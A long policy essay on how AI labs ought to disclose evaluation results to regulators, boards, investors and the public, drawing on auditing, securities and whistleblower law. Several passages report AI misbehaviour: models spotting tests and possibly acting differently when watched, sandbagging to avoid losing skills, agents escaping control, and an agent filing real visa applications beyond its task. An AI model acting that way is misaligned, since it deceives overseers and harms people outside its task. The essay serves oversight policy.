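The model may also recognise the test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but an auditor who saw only good behaviour would struggle to rule that out.

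Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI auditor could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work. Using customers' conversations would raise privacy problems, so records of the lab's own internal use would be a good place to start. The sample might still miss rare behaviour, and a model that infers it may be under audit may also infer that someone reads its logs.

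Audited accounts cover a year that has ended, whereas a lab can change a model or its safeguards the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Replacing a safeguard should trigger a review of the findings that relied on it. Otherwise a lab could keep displaying an audit of a system it no longer runs.

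### Who pays the auditor

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also gave a committee of the company's independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

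The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that had to undergo pollution audits. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

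Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that happened to have different auditors. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of the payment alone.

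In an AI version, every large developer would pay a fee, and the regulator would use the money to assign and pay auditors. Random assignment may be impossible at first because so few organisations can do the work, but the regulator could choose auditors from an approved list and stop a lab from dismissing one over a bad report. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the labs. They also want financial ties disclosed and a waiting period before people move between labs and auditors.

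AI evaluations would be harder to repeat than the chimney measurements in Gujarat. An auditor can measure a chimney again with the same instrument, but repeating an AI evaluation requires access to the same model, tools and settings, all of which labs would have to preserve.

Payment is only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR says it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still needs them to grant access. Anthropic removed METR's most informative evidence from a public review, which shows how much control a lab can have over an auditor it does not pay. A regulator should therefore guarantee access and settle disputes about redactions, as well as collect the fees.

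### Penalties

A company facing an SEC case stands to lose more than the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that faced federal action for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The study estimated from share-price changes that reputational damage cost the companies over 7.5 times as much, because customers and lenders trusted them less and offered them worse terms.

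A lab that hides a danger to outsiders may lose little reputation when it is caught. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal costs, which leaves little sign of a separate loss of reputation. Investors and customers apparently punish a company much more for deceiving them than for harming strangers. Official penalties would therefore have to provide most of the deterrent against hiding alarming results, and the American AI laws set them very low.

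| Law | Maximum fine | Who can enforce it | What staff who report get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal securities law | A set amount per violation or the company's gain, whichever is greater | SEC and, for fraud, injured investors; prosecutors in criminal cases | Protection from retaliation and, in large cases, 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Protection for some staff |
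| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Nothing in the act itself, but state labour law applies |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | European Commission | Protection under EU whistleblower law |

Suppose that hiding a result lets a lab release a model a month early and earn an extra $300 million. If the lab has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $1.5 billion to offset the expected gain ($300 million ÷ 0.2). California, which can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, would need to prove 1,500 violations to reach that figure. The EU, which caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, could reach it only if the company's turnover were at least $50 billion.

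California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers the right failures. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false statement that the act bans, or breaking its own safety framework. But the section doesn't specify how to count violations, which could matter as much as the maximum penalty.

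### Enforcement in California so far

The clearest public allegation under SB 53 concerns missing information. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

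The complaint looks fairly strong, because anyone can compare the framework with the system cards. The maximum penalty is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. The case also shows that outsiders can check whether a lab has reported what it promised to report without special access, but they can't check whether a tier would have been right had the lab reported one.

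At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. As of early December, California did not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

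The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that it has worked openly to understand the problem and that the suit singles it out over something "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

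The older law may also be the stronger enforcement tool. Its maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication with the public as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

The suit also suggests that it is hard for a state to obtain test results after something has gone wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, a regulator needs a right to inspect records routinely, before there is a dispute. The public will see even less, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. ZwillGen notes that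 the state's anonymised annual summaries of incidents begin only in January 2027.

### Suits by people who are not shareholders

Private class actions supplement enforcement by the SEC, which has limited resources. Cornerstone Research counted 88 securities class action settlements in 2024, worth $3.7 billion in total, with a median of $14 million. Critics often say that the company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders largely compensate former ones while the executives responsible pay little. The suits still give lawyers a reason to look for false statements.

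Investor lawsuits work because a fall in the share price gives thousands of investors a loss that a court can calculate. People exposed to a higher risk of catastrophe have no comparable loss to calculate. If a lab lies about a dangerous model and nothing goes wrong, they may have no loss at all, and if a catastrophe follows, the lab may be unable to pay for the damage. SB 53 also does not let them sue over a breach, according to the National Law Review.

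In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to meet that test by diverting staff time to fight the practice it was challenging. Plaintiffs can win an injunction or get money back, but not damages.

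The groups' complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, dated 10 November, on harm that insurers might be unable to cover. Anthropic had warned investors that people might use its candour against it, and the groups did so within days. This strengthens the case for protecting labs that honestly disclose bad results, because being more open should not make a company easier to sue.

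California's Proposition 65 is a disclosure law that private people can enforce without having been injured. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the penalty, provided they give 60 days' notice and public prosecutors have not taken up the case. The law has led many companies to reformulate their products, but also to put warnings on almost everything. An AI version should cover only failures that a court can judge easily, such as a missing report. Until there are testing standards, a court hearing a private suit over whether a lab had tested hard enough would mostly be guessing.

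### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees are often the best source of information about hidden results. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees who were named, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result of reporting.

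Since 2010 the SEC has had to pay qualifying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion. It also forbids anyone, including private companies, to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 for requiring staff to give up their right to a whistleblower award in their exit agreements.

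In July 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of something similar. According to The Washington Post, they told the SEC that the company's agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about the agreements, introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI staff who report dangers. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case. The SEC's rule would be of limited use to a researcher who wants to report a dangerous model, unless the lab has also misled investors.

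SB 53 partly fills this gap. According to ZwillGen, a developer may not stop covered employees from disclosing information that gives them reasonable cause to believe its activities endanger the public. The National Law Review notes that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds an alarming transcript may not qualify.

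California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, which include many alarming results because the state defines an incident so narrowly. New York's labour law is better here because it protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

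The remedies are weak too. SB 53 limits relief to injunctions and legal fees, according to *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). Adding an SEC-style whistleblower award would not help much by itself. Thirty per cent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which is unlikely to tempt someone whose shares in a lab are worth several million dollars. Larger penalties would make both the fine and the award more effective.

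Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report is about that executive. In the 2024 version, Anthropic also committed to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, though not of whether its safety judgments were right. These measures are a good way to catch honest mistakes, but staff who think the whole leadership is hiding a result need a way to report it outside the company.

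### What can start before there are testing standards

Certification could start now if it covered facts that the lab can check. An executive could certify that the list of tests is complete, that the reported scores match the records, that the lab has described any difference between the tested model and the one in use, and that alarming results reach senior management within a set time. An executive who lies about any of these should face a personal penalty, but nobody should face prison for honestly misjudging whether a model has crossed a vague threshold.

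Auditors could verify the same facts. They could randomly sample test runs from the lab's computer logs and check whether the lab had reported them, which would expose a lab that ran a test five times and published only the best score. They could also compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the released one. This work resembles ordinary auditing and doesn't require anyone to agree on what counts as a safe model. Stronger whistleblower protection, larger penalties and a right to inspect records don't depend on testing standards either.

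An auditor needs standards to give an opinion that a model is safe. The standards would have to set a minimum effort for bringing out dangerous abilities, a method for checking whether a model recognises the test, and a rule for when results expire. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could remove an auditor's accreditation. It could start by publishing the disagreements between auditors who test the same model, since nobody yet knows how large they are.

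Until then, an Illinois auditor should give separate opinions on the lab's records and on its tests. The opinion on the records could be firm, but the opinion on the tests should state how long the auditor spent trying to make the model fail, what access the lab refused, and what level of assurance the work reached.

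## Who should receive which result, and when

A disclosure rule has to match each part of a result to the people who can use it. Even an accurate, audited result is useless if the people who could act on it never see it, and sharing the full result too widely can do harm. Investors, for example, need to know that a flagship model has failed, but they don't need the prompts that broke its safeguards.

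### Directors and regulators

A lab's directors can delay a release, pay for better safeguards or replace the chief executive. They already owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so sharing results with them is fairly safe. But bad results do not always reach the board. Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, had repeatedly found listeria in its factories before a 2015 outbreak that killed three people. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. AI labs can have similar gaps. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

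The person in charge of testing should report alarming results straight to the board instead of relying on the chief executive to pass them on. Someone outside the company should also receive them, because directors may keep a result quiet to protect the business.

A regulator can compare results from several labs and order a lab to act. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies might receive the results in their own fields. This is sensible because few officials could judge both. The main danger of sharing results with regulators is theft. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and the SEC later alleged that traders had used the stolen earnings reports to make at least $4.1 million. A stolen file on biological weapons could do far more damage, so officials should read the most dangerous material at the lab and take away only the conclusions.

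Officials may also want to use a dangerous ability themselves. An intelligence agency that learns of a new hacking technique may prefer to use it in secret rather than warn the people who are vulnerable to it. A reporting law should allow results to be used only for safety and require a published count of any exceptions.

### Evaluators, defenders and rival labs

Outside evaluators can check whether a result is right if they get access to the model as well as the score. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It then publicly concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. When one report covers four labs,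 no lab has to worry that it alone will look bad. But an evaluator who works with several labs can also carry ideas from one to another.

Defenders are the people who can protect potential victims, such as software maintainers, hospitals and companies that make DNA to order. *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, promotes "differential access", which means using access to AI to favour cyber defenders over attackers. Biology needs a different version because human bodies can't be patched like software. To screen its orders more carefully, a DNA company needs to know what to look for, not how a model answered a tester's questions.

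Sometimes the defender is already a victim and doesn't know it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. A lab should tell the owner of an affected system immediately, because only the owner can check what else happened there.

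Rival labs that receive a result can check their own models and safeguards for the same ability or flaw, but they can also copy what they learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a lab's internal models could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. News that a lab had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. A jailbreak that works on several labs' models is therefore worth sharing with rivals, while a result showing that a model has greatly accelerated AI research is probably the worst one to share.

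### Investors and the public

Investors can refuse a lab money, demand a lower price or vote against its directors. They need the score, the forecast it missed and the likely effect on sales when a result is disappointing, and information about delays, costs and liability when it is alarming. The risk is that investors will welcome an alarming result. If a lab's valuation rises after it announces a dangerous ability, investors in other labs may ask why their own lab's models lack it.

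The public can avoid a product, press lawmakers for stricter rules and check whether a lab has kept its promises. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do (ARI, 2026). But publishing everything would be unsafe. Charnock and colleagues point out that attackers or a misaligned model could use details of a lab's safeguards to evade them.

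Frightening news can also make people act in ways that do not protect them. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but about 140,000 people left. They had heard conflicting statements from the plant's owner and officials, so they had good reason to distrust the governor's narrower advice. A lab announcing an alarming result should therefore state whether anyone outside the lab has used the model and whether people need to do anything. It should not delay the news merely because it is frightening.

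A lab's warning about its model can also serve as advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because of possible misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but outsiders had no good way to tell. They could judge better if labs reported every alarming result on the same form, including the number of attempts, the failures and any restrictions the lab has imposed. A lab that calls its model frighteningly powerful but sells it without new restrictions gives readers reason to be sceptical.

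These considerations suggest the following allocation:

| Recipient | Disappointing result | Alarming result | What the lab should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Within days | Within days, from the head of testing | Working methods of causing harm |
| Regulator | In the next periodic report | Within 72 hours, in confidence | Copies of material that officials can inspect at the lab |
| Outside evaluators | If they are testing the model | While the lab confirms the result, with access to the model | Commercial secrets unrelated to the test |
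| Affected defenders | With the public | As soon as they can do something useful | Anything they don't need for defence |
| Rival labs | With the public | A short warning through the regulator | Training methods |
| Investors | With the public, once confirmed | With the public | Methods and trade secrets |
| Public | With investors | The main finding once confirmed, or later with permission | Methods and unrepaired flaws |

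### Two plans from researchers

Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an early allocation of this kind. They would give plans for training runs and other commercially sensitive information only to the government. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive evaluation results, accounts of near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. Experts would receive about as much as developers and would advise the government on what to ask for.

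The plan rightly includes near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. But it gives rival labs too much information, because competitors learn what is achievable when they see proof that a model can do something dangerous. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A technique for aligning a model can also make it more capable, so it is unclear whether a lab should share it widely or give it only to the government.

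*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, April 2026) proposes a single report format that would satisfy the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Whenever a lab starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model is safe to use. The report would cover two threats, a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses it, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each.

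This format would make evaluation results easier to interpret because a regulator would see evidence about means (a hacking score), motive (a test for deception) and opportunity (a broken monitoring system) together, rather than as separate scores. But the lab would still write the case for its own model, so a regulator should also receive the results that count against the model, even if the lab thinks it has explained them away.

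### The federal framework and the bills in Congress

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary access. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The words "de facto" in that title suggest that the arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

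With access to the model, officials can run their own tests instead of trusting the lab's. But access that starts 30 days before release is late for a model that staff already use. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos 42 days before the company announced it, so officials given access 30 days before the announcement would have started 12 days after the staff did.

Hoefer writes that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has not written any of this into law, so a later administration could drop it.

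Three bills would create a more durable system. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July as H.R. 9925, with duties that vary with the size of the developer. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, that version would have required transparency reports on new models and incident reports, provided for licensed outside verifiers, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model even inside a lab. It would also have blocked new state laws on the same subjects. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws survive, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new version.

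The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the labs. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November proposing incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December.

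| Proposal | What happens to evaluation results | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Labs share them with government, participating developers and independent experts | Research proposal |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Labs use them to argue that a model is safe to use internally | Guide to complying with existing rules |
| June executive order | Officials can test a model themselves for up to 30 days before release | In operation, officially voluntary |
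| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, and the regulator must approve a release | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment, against federal standards | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. For evaluation results, its main advantage is that officials would produce the results themselves, so a lab could not avoid bad news by skipping a test or delay it by disputing what the score means. Its worst feature is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would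 grow 32-fold in that time.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Two other proposals deal more directly with reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, a trigger the state laws lack. Anthropic's draft bill would give independent evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That trigger is too narrow because an assessment can take weeks to complete, and a lab could argue that a dangerous model poses no imminent risk as long as it stays inside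 the company.

An earlier draft of the federal framework had a better rule. If a licensed auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have had to report it or pay up to $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the auditing and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. That is a good reason to keep the reports confidential, but the regulator should still receive them.

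### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution limits when governments can make companies speak. Courts are most lenient about requirements to state facts in advertising. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test to other compelled speech.

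The best-known securities case is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. The Dodd-Frank Act required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that could not rule this out had to state, in an SEC filing and on its website, that its products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In 2014, and again in 2015, a divided federal appeals court in Washington held that the required statement violated the First Amendment. The majority objected that it made a company accept moral blame for a war. They declined to apply the lenient test for advertising disclosures, and said the government had only speculated that the label would help. Companies still had to investigate and file reports.

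An AI law can avoid much of this problem by requiring labs to report numerical facts, such as "The model completed the task in 14 of 20 attempts," instead of verdicts. A verdict such as "This model is a threat to humanity" is an opinion that a lab may sincerely reject, and a court would probably not let the government force the lab to state it.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a more serious obstacle because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California. The state had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and it planned to publish the reports. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to reveal their opinions on contentious political subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce it. A lab could argue that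 its judgments about catastrophic risk are equally contentious. The argument would be weak against a duty to publish test scores but stronger against a duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The only ruling so far on a comparable AI law favours disclosure. California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI challenged the law as compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability, as Pao and colleagues report. The decision was preliminary, and xAI was appealing it in June. The judge's reasoning also supports disclosing disappointing results more than alarming ones, because consumers choosing a chatbot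 can use information about reliability but have less use for a biology score on a model they cannot buy.

Requirements to report confidentially are probably more likely to survive a legal challenge than requirements to publish. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the SEC. The appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge, stressing that only the SEC would see the information, and found it too early to decide whether the SEC could publish it. But courts give securities regulation unusual leeway, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately give the state the names of their major donors. That case concerned freedom of association, but the state had also weakened its position by accidentally putting almost 2,000 confidential filings online.

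A legislature should write the duty to report confidentially and the duty to publish as separate provisions, so that confidential reporting continues if a court strikes down the duty to publish. It could also have the regulator publish the main finding in the regulator's own words. The lab would then not have to make a public statement, and its remaining legal objection would mostly concern trade secrets. The government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it promised to keep, which is another reason to publish the conclusion without the method.

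### A flagship that disappoints

Suppose a listed American lab told investors in January that its next flagship model would complete about 70 per cent of a set of long software tasks, up from 50 per cent for its current model. On day 0, a Monday, the finished model scores 53 per cent. The timetable below is stricter than American law, which would usually let the lab wait until its next quarterly report if it didn't repeat the forecast or trade its own shares before then.

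| Day | What happens | Who knows | Who may not trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | The final test begins | Testers can see early scores | Testers |
| 0 | The model scores 53 per cent | Testers, research managers and the lab's lawyers | Everyone who knows, and the lab itself |
| 1 | Staff stop repeating the January forecast to customers and investors | The chief executive and finance chief | Same rule |
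| 7 | A second run, planned in advance, scores 52 per cent | The board and the company's accountants | Same rule |
| 11 | The lab publishes the result before the stock market opens | Everyone at once | Insiders, until investors have had time to react |
| 15 | Two full trading days have passed | Everyone | Nobody, unless they have other inside information |
| 70 | The quarterly report discusses the effect on sales | Everyone | As above |

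The public statement should give both scores, the January forecast, any change to the launch date and the likely effect on revenue. The lab can withhold its training methods and its theory of what went wrong, because those would be the most useful to rivals and an investor can value the company reasonably well without them. The AI regulator does not need a special report, because weakness alone does not make a model dangerous.

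However, a model may score low because it is deliberately holding back. In tests that Apollo Research published in 2024, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on arithmetic questions after learning that a good score would lead the developers to remove its skills. Before day 7, the lab should check whether its new model was also holding back. If the lab finds credible evidence of this, it should notify the regulator within 72 hours and should not reassure investors that the model is simply weaker than expected.

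Waiting until day 70 would save the lab some embarrassment at other people's expense. If investors trade $5 billion of its shares a day and the news will lower the price by 10 per cent, buyers over the 40 or so extra trading days would overpay by about $20 billion in total. The final losses would be smaller because some buyers would resell before the news and pass the loss on, but the people who sold on day 14 would still have received too much.

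A private lab would have to tell only the people buying its shares, not the public.

### A model that crosses the biology threshold

Suppose another listed lab tests a model that its staff have used for three weeks but no customer has used. On day 0, again a Monday, the model crosses the lab's own threshold for dangerous help in biology. The lab has 72 hours to notify a regulator and 14 days to confirm the result.

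| Day | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab stops every use of the model except testing and repair | Testers, senior executives and the security team learn the score |
| 1 | Staff start searching three weeks of internal logs for misuse | The board hears from the head of testing |
| 3 | The lab sends its first notice | The regulator learns the score, the kind of test and who has used the model |
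| 4 to 13 | Outside specialists repeat the test under a plan fixed in advance | The specialists get supervised access at the lab |
| 14 | An independent reviewer confirms the result | The regulator and board get a full account |
| 15 | The regulator sends confidential warnings | Rival labs learn that they should test for this ability, and DNA companies learn which checks to tighten |
| 18 | Publication is due, but the regulator allows a delay of up to 30 days | The public learns nothing yet |
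| 42 | The lab finishes its security work and publishes the main finding | Everyone |
| 44 | Two full trading days have passed, and the trading ban ends | Everyone |

The lab asks for the delay because its security is too weak to protect such a valuable model, and announcing the result would attract thieves. This is a better reason than fear of bad publicity, and it has an end date. The regulator should inspect the work during the delay, and the lab must not tell anyone that its models are below the threshold. If the main finding leaks, the lab must confirm it immediately.

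Everyone who learns the result before day 42 must not trade shares in the lab or in any other company the news could affect, such as a rival lab or a vaccine maker. This includes the regulator's staff, the outside specialists and the people who receive the warnings on day 15. The lab should also suspend share sales and buybacks. The warnings need not name the lab, but some recipients will guess which one it is because there are so few frontier developers.

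On day 42 the lab publishes the kind of danger, its threshold, the number of attempts and successes, the date of the first result, and how long staff had used the model. It also reports what it found in the logs and what it has changed. It withholds the test questions, the model's answers and the remaining weak points in its security. Most of that should stay secret indefinitely.

After the figures are published, the regulator still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough before the model can be released. The lab should not resume ordinary internal use until the regulator has decided. Outside experts can use the figures to argue that the regulator is being too lenient or too strict.

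The timetable becomes harder to follow if a quarterly securities report is due on day 30, in the middle of the delay. A warning that the lab's models "may" one day cross a safety threshold would mislead investors, since one already has. The lab could instead disclose that an unreleased model had crossed one of its safety thresholds, without naming the field. This would tell investors the most important fact without helping thieves much, though journalists would immediately ask which threshold it was. Congress should decide in advance whether such a statement is enough, so that a lab's lawyers do not have to choose between following the SEC's rules and the AI regulator's hours before a filing deadline.
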